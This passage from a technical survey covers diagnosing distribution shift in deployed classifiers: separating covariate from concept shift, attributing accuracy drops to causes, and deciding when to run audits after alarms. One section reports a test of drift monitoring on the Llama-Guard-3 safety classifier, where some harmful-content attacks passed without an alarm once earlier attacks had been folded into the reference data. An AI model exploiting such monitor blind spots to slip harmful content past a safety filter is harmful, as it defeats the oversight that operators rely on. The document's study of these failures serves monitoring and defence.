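On three tabular data sets, the main monitor detected concept shifts after an average of 116, 173 and 190 labelled cases. A betting test from Podkopaev and Ramdas, with the same 1% limit on false alarms, took 537, 803 and 603. The monitored models predicted numbers rather than classes. In simulations of all three diagnoses on medical-spending records, the evidence from the two monitors followed the pattern in the table. But the published curves are averages over 200 runs, so they do not show how often a single run leads to the right diagnosis.

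The rule for two alarms is the weak point. The main monitor raises an alarm if the relation between inputs and labels has changed or if the density ratio is inaccurate, without distinguishing between them. If sicker patients arrive at the same time as the new treatment, both monitors can raise an alarm, and the rule would attribute both alarms to the change in patients alone.

The false-alarm guarantee also requires the p-values to be independent when nothing has changed. Early versions of the paper left out a condition for this, and a later version added it. The condition holds for the covariate-shift test described here.

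### Two readings from one comparison

*What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) describes a monitor that measures changes in the inputs separately from changes in how the inputs relate to the labels. The monitor pools equal numbers of old and new labelled cases and trains two classifiers to guess whether a case is old or new. The first receives only the inputs, and the second also receives the label. If the second is more accurate, the relation between inputs and labels has changed.

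Let Z indicate whether a case is old or new. Mutual information, I, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It satisfies

I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X),

where the first term on the right is the input reading and the second is the concept reading. To estimate them, the monitor computes each classifier's cross-entropy, the average of −ln(probability given to the right answer), on cases not used to train it. Pure guessing gives ln 2, or 0.693. The input reading is 0.693 minus the cross-entropy of the input-only classifier. The concept reading is that cross-entropy minus the cross-entropy of the other classifier.

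With perfect classifiers, the hospital would get these readings.

| Situation | Input reading | Concept reading |
|---|---|---|
| Sicker patients | 0.024 | 0 |
| New treatment | 0 | 0.017 |
| Deaths double | 0.014 | 0.010 |
| Half of high results recorded as normal | 0.010 | 0.009 |

The concept reading stays at zero under covariate shift, however sick the patients become. It is positive but small for the new treatment. A reading of 0.017 needs about 1,000 labelled patients, half of them recent, to be three standard errors above zero. The last two rows look much alike, although one problem requires updating the classifier and the other requires repairing the link. The readings describe only the recorded data, so they can't show whether the patients or the records changed.

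Real classifiers are imperfect, which biases the readings. Oda (2026), in *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*, proves that the concept reading is too high by at most the input-only classifier's shortfall from the best possible one, and too low by at most the other classifier's shortfall. An operator worried about falsely diagnosing concept shift should therefore improve the input-only classifier first. In one artificial test with 6,000 labelled cases from each period, the readings separated concept shift from covariate shift perfectly with up to 128 inputs, only two of them informative.

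A third possible result is that the old and new data overlap too little to compare. The two readings add up to at most 0.693, so the concept reading must be small when the input reading is large. If the reference patients are all adults and the new ones are all children, age alone identifies the period. The input reading is then 0.693 and the concept reading is zero, even if the illness works quite differently in children. The monitor therefore gives this third result when the input reading exceeds 90% of the maximum. In that case, Oda advises collecting new data or resetting the reference.

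### The trial of the two-axis monitor

Oda tested the monitor on 40 simulated streams of 20,000 cases. In 20 of them the labelling rule changed after 10,000 cases, in 10 only the inputs changed, and in 10 nothing changed. The monitor raised no false alarms, detected all 30 changes and identified the type of each correctly. Detection took 500 to 1,650 cases. At 95% confidence, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 9%, based on 40 runs, and the true miss rate as high as about 12%, based on the 30 runs with a change.

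The table compares the monitor with three others at their default settings. Two of the others do not name a type, so Oda scored the response each implies, which is retraining for a detector that tracks errors and reweighting for one that tracks inputs.

| Detector | False alarms | Missed changes | Correct type | Delay in cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-axis monitor | 0% | None | 100% | 500–1,650 |
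| Stream detector from 2004 | 65% | 5% | 50% | 21–660 |
| Input-only detector | 0% | All changes in the labelling rule | 50% | 1,000 |
| WATCH, in Oda's version | 20% | 60% on one kind of stream | 100% | 34–5,506 |

WATCH was much faster on abrupt changes, with delays of 34 to 51 cases on one kind of stream. Oda wrote the tested version from the published code and ran it under the trial's own protocol, so WATCH may be capable of better results.

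The concept reading needs labels, so any wait for labels delays it by the same amount. When Oda held labels back by 1,000 and then 2,000 cases, the delay in detecting a change in the labelling rule rose from 1,300 cases to 2,300 and 3,300. Detection of input changes was unaffected. For the hospital, the two-week wait for outcomes would add about 200 patients to the delay.

Oda also measured whether the diagnosis was useful. Retraining after each alarm used 2,000 labels. It raised accuracy from 86.7% to 91.7% on one kind of stream with a changed labelling rule and from 60.4% to 86.2% on the other. When only the inputs had changed, it raised accuracy from 89.4% to just 89.6%. In that case, the monitor's diagnosis avoided retraining and saved the 2,000 labels. This figure leaves out the labels the monitor uses to compute the concept reading. An operator could use those labels for retraining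 too, so the real saving may be smaller.

A classifier may need retraining even when only its inputs have changed. The hospital can leave its classifier alone when patients are sicker, because predicting death after a high result is still the best guess. But in the simulation by Podkopaev and Ramdas where points spread around a circle, the old straight-line classifier failed even though the labelling rule stayed the same. Retraining on labelled cases from the new region would help there.

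The trial never produced the verdict that data are incomparable, because none of the input changes was large enough. Its streams also never combined input and concept changes. In real recordings of insects at changing temperatures, each of five documented changes moved the input reading to between 0.26 and 0.31 and the concept reading to between 0.13 and 0.24. The monitor reports a concept shift whenever the concept reading is high enough, so an operator should look at both readings as well as the verdict.

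### Identifying shifts in medical images without labels

In radiology, a change in how common a disease is and a change of scanner can affect a classifier's outputs in similar ways. In *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) distinguish the two without current labels. They look for changes in both the classifier's outputs and the features from a second network, which was trained without labels to summarise images in general. The features are needed because, on chest X-rays, outputs alone revealed fewer than 5% of changes in the share of female patients.

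If either comparison finds a shift, the method takes these steps.

1. Estimate how common each class now is from the classifier's probabilities, assuming label shift.
2. Resample the reference images to match those class frequencies.
3. Compare the image features again. If the difference has disappeared, diagnose a change in class frequencies.
4. If a difference remains, the images themselves have changed. Check the classifier's outputs: if they differed before the resampling but no longer do, diagnose both changes, and otherwise diagnose covariate shift alone.

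If pneumonia becomes twice as common, resampling doubles the share of reference images with pneumonia, and their features should then match those of the new images. If the hospital has instead bought a new scanner, resampling cannot reproduce its images, and the features still differ.

The team tested the method on chest X-rays, mammograms and retinal photographs, repeating each test 200 times with fresh samples.

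| Change | Current images | Correct diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner or image source | 500, or 250 mammogram exams | 89% |
| Class frequencies | 500 | 85% |
| Class frequencies | 1,000 | 95% |
| Both kinds of change | 1,000 | 85% |

These figures are averages over data sets and sizes of shift, and performance on mixed shifts varied. With 1,000 images, the method recognised every case in retinal photographs where both the image source and the class frequencies had changed, but only 77% of such cases in one chest X-ray collection.

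A diagnosis of covariate shift does not distinguish a new scanner from a new patient population, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest also tracking recorded details such as age and sex. The method has no category for concept shift, and it would miss a change like the hospital's new treatment. The paper defines a change in class frequencies as one that leaves p(y | x) the same, but the resampling step relies on p(x | y) staying the same, as in label shift.

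### How much of the drop each change explains

An operator who knows that both the inputs and the labels changed cannot tell from that alone which to deal with first. For example, both the patients and the error rates might change for a classifier that predicts which patients will return to hospital within 30 days.

| Age group | Old share of patients | New share | Old error | New error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
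| Under 65 | 80% | 40% | 5% | 10% |
| 65 and over | 20% | 60% | 15% | 15% |

Overall error rises from 7% to 13%, but how much of the rise is attributed to the age mix depends on whether the mix or the error rates are changed first. Changing the age mix first raises error to 11%, which attributes four of the six points to the mix and two to the error rates. Changing the error rates first also raises error to 11%, which reverses the split. The order matters because error rises five points among younger patients, who make up 80% of all patients under the old mix and 40% under the new one.

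Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, compare the error rates on a mix between the old and the new. This shared distribution gives the most weight to inputs that are common in both periods:

s(x) ∝ p(x)q(x) / (p(x) + q(x)).

For patients under 65 this gives 0.8 × 0.4/1.2 = 0.267, and for older patients 0.2 × 0.6/0.8 = 0.15. Scaled to sum to 1, the shares are 64% and 36%. The calculation then goes from the old situation to the new one in three steps.

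| Age mix | Error rates | Overall error | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | Old | 7.0% | |
| Shared | Old | 8.6% | +1.6 |
| Shared | New | 11.8% | +3.2 |
| New | New | 13.0% | +1.2 |

In general, let r_p(x) and r_q(x) be the classifier's expected loss on input x in the reference and current data. Then

R_cur − R_ref = (E_s[r_p] − E_p[r_p]) + E_s[r_q − r_p] + (E_q[r_q] − E_s[r_q]),

where the subscript on E shows which distribution of inputs the average uses. The equation always holds, because E_s[r_p] and E_s[r_q] each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. The shared distribution is needed because the reference data contain no evidence about r_p(x) for inputs that never occurred in them.

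When the deployed classifier has many inputs, the operator trains a domain classifier to distinguish reference cases from current ones, using equal numbers of each. The operator then weights each reference case by its predicted probability of being current, and each current case by its predicted probability of being from the reference data. These weights never exceed 1, whereas a density ratio can grow without limit.

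The method needs labels from both periods, but fewer from the current period than retraining would need. In the age example, with 1,000 labelled patients from each period, the 3.2-point drop attributed to changed error rates has a standard error of about 1.5 points. With only 200 labelled patients from the current period, the standard error is about 2.7 points, which is too large to show that this part of the drop is real.

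The repair to try depends on which term is large. If the first term is large, the new cases include more of the difficult kinds already in the training data, and reweighting the training data may be enough. If the middle term is large, the operator may need new labels or new features. If the last term is large, the classifier does badly on kinds of cases that used to be rare, and the operator should collect more of those cases.

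Cai and colleagues tried this decomposition on employment predictions from US census data. A classifier trained in West Virginia without information on education had 70% accuracy there and 61% in Maryland, and the decomposition attributed much of the loss to the middle term. Adding education to the West Virginia data and retraining raised accuracy in Maryland to 70%. The underlying difference was partly that Marylanders are more educated, which would be covariate shift if education were an input but became concept shift because education was left out.

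In another test, the training data included only people aged 25 or under. Most of the drop fell in the last term, and training on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66% to 73%. When the training data covered all ages but included too many young people, more of the drop fell in the first term. Reweighting then raised accuracy from 69% to 80% without any new data.

According to the paper, the boundary between the two input terms can be arbitrary. The shared distribution is also a choice, and using the smaller of p(x) and q(x) instead would change the three terms in the age example from 1.6, 3.2 and 1.2 points to 1.3, 3.3 and 1.3.

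### Shapley attribution

*Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) averages each change's contribution over all possible orders, which avoids having to choose one. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint gain among players. In the age example, the new age mix accounts for four points if it comes first and two if it comes second, so its share is three points. The new error rates account for the other three.

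The method can also divide the drop among many changes. The operator draws a causal graph, a diagram of which variables influence which. Each variable's distribution, given the variables that influence it, counts as one player. The method then uses importance weighting to estimate the error for every combination of old and new distributions. Three players give eight combinations, but 20 give more than a million, so large graphs need approximations.

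The attributions add up to the total change, and a distribution that has not changed gets an attribution of zero. An attribution can be negative, since a change may improve accuracy. The method needs labels from both periods, data on every variable in the graph, and overlap between the old and new data.

The method also needs the right causal graph. When deaths in the hospital double, the classifier's error rises from 8% to 11%. If the graph has an arrow from death (a stand-in for the severity of the illness) to the blood result, the method attributes all three points to the change in the death rate. If the arrow goes from the blood result to death, it attributes 0.8 points to the change in the inputs and 2.2 to the change in the relation between inputs and deaths. The same records fit both graphs. Zhang and colleagues point out that data alone generally cannot determine the direction of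 the arrows, so the operator needs outside knowledge to choose the graph.

In the main case, a classifier predicted deaths in intensive care. It was trained on patients in the Midwest, after many older patients were removed, and applied in the South, where only 250 labelled patients were used. Its Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, rose by 0.0366 (lower is better). The method attributed 0.0108 of that rise, or 29.5%, to age. Retraining with more older Midwestern patients reduced the rise by 36.6%, which worked better than retraining on the few southern patients or on both sets combined.

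The team had created the shift in age themselves, so the case shows that the method can find a planted cause. It is weaker evidence that the rest of the attribution is correct, because there was no known answer to compare it with. The paper also reports some variance in the estimated weights.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) extends the approach to software that outlines diseased areas in scans. It separates the effect of a new scanner from that of radiologists who draw the outlines differently. A difference in how radiologists draw the outlines can lower measured accuracy even though the software works as well as before.

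### Attributing the drop to single features

An operator who learns that the inputs explain most of a drop still has to find out which ones. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (Feng, Singh and colleagues, 2024) first divides the drop between inputs and labels, then scores each feature's role in both parts, without needing a causal graph. The method's first stage changes the inputs before the labels, so it gives yet another answer for the age example.

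| Method | Age mix | Error rates within age groups |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | 4.0 points | 2.0 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Cai and colleagues | 2.8 | 3.2 |

Either change alone would add four points, but both together add only six. Each method has its own rule for dividing the two-point overlap, and none of the resulting divisions is wrong. An operator should therefore not base a decision on whether one cause gets slightly more than half.

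Feng and colleagues score each feature by how well a shift in that feature alone would reproduce the change in error across groups of patients. A score of 1 means that the shift reproduces the change in every group. They average each feature's contribution over different combinations with other features, as in a Shapley value. They assume a simple form for each partial shift instead of using a causal graph. For example, when they shift some inputs, they assume that those inputs influence the others and not the reverse.

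They tested the method on a classifier that predicts whether patients will return to hospital within 30 days. Its accuracy was 70% on patients in general and 53% on patients with heart failure, with 3,750 labelled patients in each group. Most of the drop came from differences in the inputs. Comparing the averages of each input would not have helped much, because nearly every input differed significantly between the groups. The decomposition gave the highest scores to two diagnoses, drug-related or toxic conditions and mental or substance-use disorders in remission. Doctors at the hospital found this plausible, since more than 80% of its heart-failure patients reported current or past substance use.

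A second classifier predicted who has public health insurance. It was 84% accurate on 3,000 labelled people in Nebraska and 66% accurate on 6,000 in Louisiana. Here most of the drop came from a change in the relation between inputs and labels, and income was clearly the most important feature. Feng and colleagues suggest that the cost of living may explain this.

The method also provides confidence intervals, which show how much detail the data support. Even with 3,750 patients on each side, the intervals were too wide to rank the two leading diagnoses. An operator with only the 200 labels from a confirmation check is unlikely to get a reliable ranking of dozens of features.

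The same caution applies to groups of patients. In the age example, a check of 200 recent predictions would include about 80 patients under 65, with eight mistakes instead of the usual four. Even if nothing had changed, eight or more mistakes would occur about one time in 20. Also, the group with the highest error rate may not have caused the rise. Older patients have the higher error rate, at 15%, but that rate did not change, while the rate among younger patients doubled.

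### Locating changed features without labels

Without current labels, the operator can still look for features that have changed, but testing each feature separately can miss a fault. Suppose 200 in 1,000 patients normally have a high blood result. Sicker patients then arrive, raising the number to 400, but a fault in the link to the laboratory causes half of those results to be recorded as normal. The record still shows 200 high results, so a test of how often that feature is high finds no change.

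*Feature Shift Detection* (Kulinski, Bagchi and Inouye, 2020) therefore tests each feature's distribution given all the others. If the same patients usually also have a high result on a kidney test, the records now contain many patients with a high kidney result and a normal blood result. The method can detect this combination because it used to be rare. Kulinski and colleagues designed it for sensor networks in which an attacker replaces one sensor's readings, for example by replaying the previous day's data.

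Running a separate test for every feature would be slow, so they fit a model of the joint density p(x) and use its gradient. For feature j,

∂/∂x_j log p(x_j | x_−j) = ∂/∂x_j log p(x),

where x_−j stands for all the other features. This holds because p(x) = p(x_j | x_−j) p(x_−j), and the second factor does not depend on x_j. A single calculation of the gradient therefore covers all the features, and the method compares the gradients of models fitted to the old and new data.

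Kulinski and colleagues assume that an attacker controls only some of the sensors and that the sensors do not influence one another. In the hospital example, the faulty blood results also make the kidney results look unusual given the blood results, so the test may flag both features. The test also can't show whether a change matters, since a feature may shift greatly without affecting the classifier. It would miss the new treatment entirely.

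### Separating population change from data faults

Even if the diagnosis points to the right feature, the operator still has to find out whether the people or the records changed. *Tracing Distribution Shifts with Causal System Maps* (2025) proposes using a series of linked diagrams to do this. In its example, a company notices a change in how a model ranks promotions and attributes it to features that describe user activity. Engineers then examine the diagram of the subsystem that computes those features. If they find no internal cause, such as a failed job or changed code, they look for an external one, such as a temporary outage or a lasting change in behaviour. Retraining may be needed only if the change is lasting. The diagrams narrow the search, but someone may still have to find the fault by hand.

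Counterfactual Model Testing (Leest and colleagues, October 2026) estimates, without current labels, how much a known fault harms accuracy. It uses labelled reference data and the pipeline's records, such as whether a link between two tables failed or how old a stored value was.

1. Compare the pipeline's records from the two periods to find which steps have changed.
2. Reproduce each fault in the labelled reference data.
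3. Weight the reference cases to match the current population, using only inputs that the faults did not affect.
4. Run the classifier on the altered data and compare its predictions with the known labels.
5. Repeat the test with one fault removed. The difference is the estimated gain from repairing it.

In the hospital example, changing half of the high results in the reference data to normal lowers accuracy from 92% to 86%, so repairing the link would raise accuracy by six points. If sicker patients have also arrived, and the unaffected inputs capture how much sicker they are, the test gives an accuracy of 77% with the fault and 89% without it. The repair would then raise accuracy by 12 points, because the fault affects twice as many patients.

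Leest and colleagues defined tests for six kinds of fault: missing values, failed links between tables, outdated stored values, delayed event data, changes in how source data is converted to features, and updates that change several features at once. They added such faults to real data in which the population also differed between periods. The table shows the average error of the accuracy estimates, in percentage points, for missing values and failed links. TableShift is a collection of 12 prediction tasks on tabular data.

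| What the method corrects for | TableShift | Music subscriptions | Loan defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.4 | 13.5 | 6.7 |
| Population, by ordinary importance weighting | 2.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 |
| Data faults only | 2.7 | 12.3 | 5.6 |
| Population and data faults | 1.7 | 3.0 | 1.5 |

Correcting for both was best in all three columns, though for loans the advantage over ordinary importance weighting was small. Simpler methods occasionally did better with other performance measures and kinds of fault. The main tests assumed that the operator knew about every fault. Errors were larger when four faults occurred together and the operator knew about only some of them.

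The team then simulated 12 weeks of monitoring for the music-streaming service, with five faults and labels that arrived 37 days late. In week 6, a failed link affected many users, but repairing it would have helped little. A change in how payment types were converted did more damage. In week 9, correcting the currency units would have helped most, but a test on the old population wrongly suggested that it would do slight harm. By week 12, refreshing outdated activity data would have lowered the F1 score, because the loss in recall outweighed the gain in precision.

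In week 8, the classifier's performance fell sharply and the method missed it. None of the added faults caused the drop, but the share of users who left had nearly doubled since the week before, for reasons Leest and colleagues could not establish. The weighting step assumes that users with the same unaffected inputs still behave as they did in the reference data, so it can't reproduce every change in behaviour and would also miss the hospital's new treatment.

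## Running diagnosis only after an alarm

Diagnosis takes labels and staff time, so an operator may prefer to run a lightweight monitor constantly and start diagnosis only after an alarm. *A Hierarchical, Nonparametric, Sequential Change-Detection Test* (Alippi, Boracchi and Roveri, 2011) proposed this kind of design for data streams. One test runs constantly on the stream, and when it detects a change, a second test checks whether the change is real. *Hierarchical Change-Detection Tests* (2016), by the same team, describes the first test as a simple trigger and the second as a more sophisticated analysis of recent data.

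Running diagnosis only after an alarm can save money in two ways. A diagnosis may cost less than what the operator would otherwise do, such as retraining the classifier or labelling a full audit. In Oda's trial, for example, the operator learned that only the inputs had changed and so didn't need the 2,000 labels that retraining would have required. Even an expensive diagnosis may cost little per year if it is seldom run.

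If diagnosis takes very little work, waiting for an alarm saves almost nothing. *When Your Model Stops Working* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps a histogram of how outcomes compare with the model's predicted probabilities. An alarm can mean that calibration has improved or worsened, and the operator can tell which just by looking at the histogram. However, a diagnosis that needs 1,000 labelled patients may be practical only if it is run rarely.

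### How often diagnosis runs

Suppose accuracy drops in 2% of weeks, or about once a year. The alarm goes off in 80% of those weeks and in 5% of normal weeks. Diagnosis, which here includes the labelled check that confirms the drop, detects 95% of real drops and finds nothing wrong in 90% of normal weeks. The table covers 1,000 weeks and assumes that errors in the alarm and the diagnosis are independent.

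| | Weeks with a real drop | Normal weeks | Share with a real drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weeks | 20 | 980 | 2% |
| Weeks with an alarm | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| Alarms that diagnosis confirms | 15.2 | 4.9 | 76% |
| Drops found by diagnosing every week | 19 | 98 | 16% |

Diagnosis runs in 6.5% of weeks, or three to four times a year. Three in four alarms are false, because normal weeks are much more common than weeks with a drop. After diagnosis, about three in four of the remaining alarms are real. But the whole system detects only 76% of drops, which is less than either stage would detect alone.

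Diagnosing every week would detect 95% of drops, but it would also produce about five false findings for each real one. So the alarm would be useful as a filter even if diagnosis took no effort.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) warns that engineers who receive frequent false alerts begin to ignore or disable them. In its simulations of 30-day monitoring periods, the population stability index, a common measure of change in a feature's distribution, often raised false alarms when batches had fewer than about 200 cases. Stricter thresholds reduced false alarms but often missed more real changes. An automatic diagnosis could instead dismiss most false alarms before anyone sees them.

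### When constant diagnosis is better

Let p be the share of weeks with a real drop, a the share of those weeks in which the alarm goes off, and s the share of real drops that diagnosis recognises. Let α be the alarm's false-alarm rate and β the rate of false findings by diagnosis. The share of weeks with an alarm is q = pa + (1 − p)α. If monitoring costs M a week, a diagnosis costs D, an unnecessary repair costs F and a missed drop costs L, the average weekly costs are

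diagnosis after alarms: M + qD + (1 − p)αβF + p(1 − as)L

constant diagnosis: D + (1 − p)βF + p(1 − s)L.

Constant diagnosis is therefore cheaper when

ps(1 − a)L > (1 − q)D + (1 − p)(1 − α)βF − M.

Suppose a diagnosis takes ten staff hours, an unnecessary repair takes 40, and running the monitor takes almost none. Diagnosing only after alarms takes 34 hours a year, plus about 10 for unnecessary repairs. Constant diagnosis takes 520 hours, plus about 204 for unnecessary repairs. The additional 680 hours a year catch one more drop every five years, so constant diagnosis is worthwhile only if a missed drop does more harm than losing about 3,400 hours of staff time. A hospital might well put the harm above that, but a music-streaming service probably would not.

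The harm depends on how long the drop goes unnoticed. If the drop persists and the alarm has an independent 80% chance of catching it each week, the chance of missing it three weeks in a row is 0.8%. But the missed 20% may instead be changes that the alarm can never detect, such as the new treatment when the monitor uses only blood results, and those failures can last for months. The hospital could limit them by also running a labelled diagnosis every 13 weeks, whether or not there has been an alarm. This adds at most four runs a year and gives a 95% chance of finding a lasting drop within three months.

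The calculation also assumes that alarms stay rare. After a lasting benign shift, an alarm based on inputs may go off every week, and the operator would then be running diagnosis constantly anyway. Cao's trigger similarly requested labels for nearly every case in Alaska.

### When both stages make the same mistakes

Yu and colleagues point out that the alarm limits the whole system's performance. Diagnosis can only dismiss alarms, so it cannot catch a drop that the alarm missed, and it cannot add false alarms. In the example, the system will miss at least 20% of drops and raise false alarms in at most 5% of normal weeks. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptation with Hierarchical Hypothesis Testing* (2017) analyses each test's error rates separately, but those rates do not determine how often both tests are wrong in the same week.

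If the alarm catches 80% of real drops and diagnosis on its own would recognise 95%, running diagnosis only after an alarm will catch between 75% and 80% of them, so it hardly matters how the two methods' mistakes are related.

Diagnosis is wrong in 10% of normal weeks, and it matters a great deal how many of those weeks also have a false alarm. They could include all of the weeks with a false alarm or none of them, so the share of confirmed alarms that are real could range from about a quarter to 100%. If diagnosis confirms half of the false alarms, the share is 38% instead of 76%.

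The alarm and the diagnosis are likely to make the same mistake if they use the same kind of evidence. Suppose a festival brings many young visitors to the hospital for a week, and the classifier is as accurate for them as for everyone else. If both stages compare inputs, the alarm will go off and the diagnosis will find a real change in the inputs. Checking outcomes for a random sample of patients would show that accuracy had not fallen.

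### Reusing the data that caused the alarm

Suppose the hospital raises an alarm when at least 23 of 200 predictions are wrong. If the true error rate is still 8%, this happens by chance in about 5% of batches. Those batches average 24 mistakes, so the error rate appears to be 12%. Repeating the check on the same batch would confirm every false alarm. A decomposition method from the previous section would then divide the apparent four-point rise between causes, although the true error rate had not changed.

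After a false alarm, the expected number of mistakes in another 200 patients is back to 16, and the same threshold dismisses about 95% of these alarms. It confirms 97% of rises to the 16% error rate under the new treatment, but only 44% of rises to the 11% error rate for the sicker patients. A hospital that needs to catch the smaller rise would have to check more patients.

It also takes about four weeks to collect fresh data on another 200 patients and their outcomes. In the meantime, the hospital can use the batch that triggered the alarm to form a theory about the cause, as long as it tests that theory on new patients.

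If the alarm used only inputs, labels for the same batch add information. But the batch may contain unusually difficult patients by chance, so its error rate can still be misleading. Cao's trigger avoids this by labelling the next block of cases instead of the one that set it off.

### Persistence rules, cool-down periods and new references

A persistence rule starts diagnosis only if an alarm lasts. If the hospital waits for alarms in two consecutive weeks, and false alarms in different weeks are independent, false alarms fall from about 2.5 a year to one in eight years. Diagnosis of a lasting drop then starts after an average of 2.8 weeks, instead of 1.25.

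The benefit is much smaller if the weekly batches overlap. When each weekly check uses the last four weeks of data, consecutive checks share three-quarters of their cases, so one unlucky week can set off several alarms in a row. Requiring alarms to persist also does not filter out a benign shift that lasts for months.

A cool-down period prevents repeated responses to the same problem. If every alarm silenced the hospital's monitor for four weeks, it would be silent about a fifth of the time, mostly because of false alarms. Limiting only the resource-intensive responses is safer. The controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers* waits at least 800 time steps between retrainings and 400 between returns to an earlier version of the model, but keeps checking accuracy throughout.

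After a lasting change, the monitor will keep raising alarms unless its reference data is replaced. Oda's monitor replaces the reference data and resets its evidence after each alarm, so its false-alarm guarantee covers only the period up to the next alarm. To keep the chance of a false alarm over the monitor's lifetime within 5%, the operator could allow 2.5% in the first period, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The limit for the fifth period would be about 0.16%, so a betting test would raise an alarm only when its evidence reached 640, instead of 20.

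Changing the monitor after an alarm can also hide a failure. In the 2011 design by Alippi and colleagues, the system treats an alarm as false if a follow-up check does not confirm it, and may then retrain the monitor. If the check was wrong and accuracy really has dropped, the retrained monitor may treat the degraded data as normal. An operator can guard against this by also setting a limit on the error rate, such as 10%, that does not change with the reference data.

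### A test of alarm, audit and repair

Sandoval and Topcu (2026), in *Regime-Conditional Verification*, tested a full sequence of responses on Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that blocks unsafe exchanges between users and a language model. They added two small models, called probes, one for exchanges the classifier passes and one for those it blocks. Each probe uses the classifier's internal features to estimate the chance that the classifier's decision is wrong. The system reverses any decision that is more likely wrong than right. When doubtful decisions become more common, the monitor raises an alarm and the following steps begin.

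1. Label 300 new cases for updating the probes, and another 300 for testing the update.
2. Refit the probes.
3. Accept the update if recall is at most five points lower than before the drift, and the share of safe exchanges blocked is at most five points higher.
4. If the update fails, label another 300 cases and try again, up to four attempts in all.
5. If no attempt passes, fine-tune the classifier itself.

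Each of ten new categories of harmful material was mixed into recorded traffic ten times, creating 100 drift episodes. A language model supplied the labels by applying a written policy.

| Outcome | Episodes | Labels per episode |
|---|---|---|
| Repaired at the first attempt | 64 | 600 |
| Repaired at a later attempt | 15 | 900 to 1,500 |
| Passed on for fine-tuning | 21 | 1,500 |

The sequence therefore repaired 79 episodes within the budget. The median cost was 600 labels and the mean was 870.

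"Repaired" means only that the updated system passed the test. Recall improved in 44 of the 79 episodes, stayed the same in 27 and fell in eight, and the median change was a gain of 1.4 points. Median recall in these episodes was already 79% before the update. The paper gives the required recall for only one episode, where it was 76%. Many of the 79 systems might have passed without repair. The audit would still have been useful, because it would have shown that the operator could skip fine-tuning.

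The test was also noisy. With 300 cases, measured recall had a standard error of three to seven points, about as large as the five-point tolerance. In another run with as many labels as the data could supply, 11 of the 21 failed episodes passed. Five of those passed on a different sample that stayed within the original label budget. Sandoval and Topcu fine-tuned the classifier for only one episode. The original classifier with refitted probes had failed that episode's 300-case test but passed on a larger set of 2,820 cases, so fine-tuning may not have been necessary.

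All 100 episodes contained real drift, so the label counts don't include labels used on false alarms. In a separate test, the monitor detected all 100 attacks but also raised an alarm on 14 of 90 streams that contained no attack. Each false alarm would use at least 600 labels. A simpler monitor, which compared the distribution of the classifier's scores with the reference, also detected every attack and raised no false alarms. It was slightly slower. Its median alarm came when attacks made up 13.4% of traffic, compared with 11.5% for the first monitor. The simpler monitor may be the better choice when labels are expensive.

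Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences of consecutive attacks, adding each attack to the reference data after a successful repair. Two of the sequences ended with an attack that raised no alarm. In one of them, attacks already made up 54% of the reference traffic, and the new attack did not change the monitor's counts enough to raise an alarm. The system runs an audit only after an alarm, so it could not check whether the attack had done harm.

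After each repair, the system's measured performance also became the standard for judging the next repair. Each repair can lower recall by up to five points and still pass, so four in a row could lower it by 20 points. Comparing every repair with the original standard would prevent this.

### Adjusting the audit to the evidence

Drift2Act, the controller in *Drift-to-Action Controllers*, never completely stops auditing. It usually labels eight recent cases at a time, but labels 32 if an unlabelled signal is at least two standard deviations above normal or the estimated error is close to the limit, and 64 if the error may exceed the limit. In the paper's cost units, 64 labels cost 3.2 and retraining costs 12, so even the largest audit costs much less than an unnecessary retraining.

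The controller adds a margin for sampling error to the audit's error rate. If the total is at most 20%, it chooses a response that takes few resources, such as recalibrating the model. Otherwise, it hands cases to people and schedules retraining or a return to an earlier version. In the test on tissue images from different hospitals, the paper reports that the error rate was never above the limit. It was above the limit at seven time steps without this rule, and at 46 when the monitor only raised alarms. With the rule, the total cost was 24.6, compared with 41.5 for retraining on a schedule.

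However, these results do not follow from the settings in the paper. For n labels at time step t, the margin is

√(ln(π²n²/(6δ_t))/(2n)), where δ_t = 0.3/(π²t²).

With 64 labels, this is 0.31 at the first step and 0.45 at step 1,000. Even if the audit found no mistakes, the total would be above the 20% limit, and the controller would hand cases to people at every step. Getting below the limit would take about 180 labels with no mistakes at the first step, and about 370 at step 1,000. The experiments are therefore weak evidence that the controller works.

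The design might still work with a sharper bound. In a single test, finding no mistakes among 64 random cases rules out an error rate above about 5% with 95% confidence. The guarantee also requires a random sample of recent cases, so an operator who labels mostly suspicious cases to find the cause should also label some random ones to measure the error rate.

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) uses a similar idea to monitor the quality of a language model's answers. A cheap model scores every answer, and a stronger model that costs eight times as much scores a sample. As a betting test gathers evidence that quality has fallen, the stronger model scores a larger share. In Li's tests, this cost 21% to 28% as much as using the stronger model for everything. The cheap scores account for 12.5 percentage points of that, so the stronger model scored roughly 9% to 16% of the answers. But detection was slower,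 and for the faintest declines the method only matched a fixed sampling rate with the same budget.

Li's system also has to distinguish a decline in the product from a change in how the stronger model scores it. The system regularly has the stronger model rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already scored. If the model's scores for these answers change, the way it scores must have changed. The system correctly identified an update to the stronger model in all 60 runs. When Li gave that model stricter instructions, which made the product look worse, the system identified the cause in 110 of 120 runs. The rescoring cannot wait for an alarm, because it has to gather evidence at least as fast as the main monitor does.

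### NannyML's workflow

NannyML's *From Reactive to Proactive* recommends estimating performance first and looking for changed inputs only if the estimate falls. This order avoids investigating every harmless change in an input. After the diagnosis, the operator chooses a response, such as retraining, changing the decision threshold or fixing the data source.

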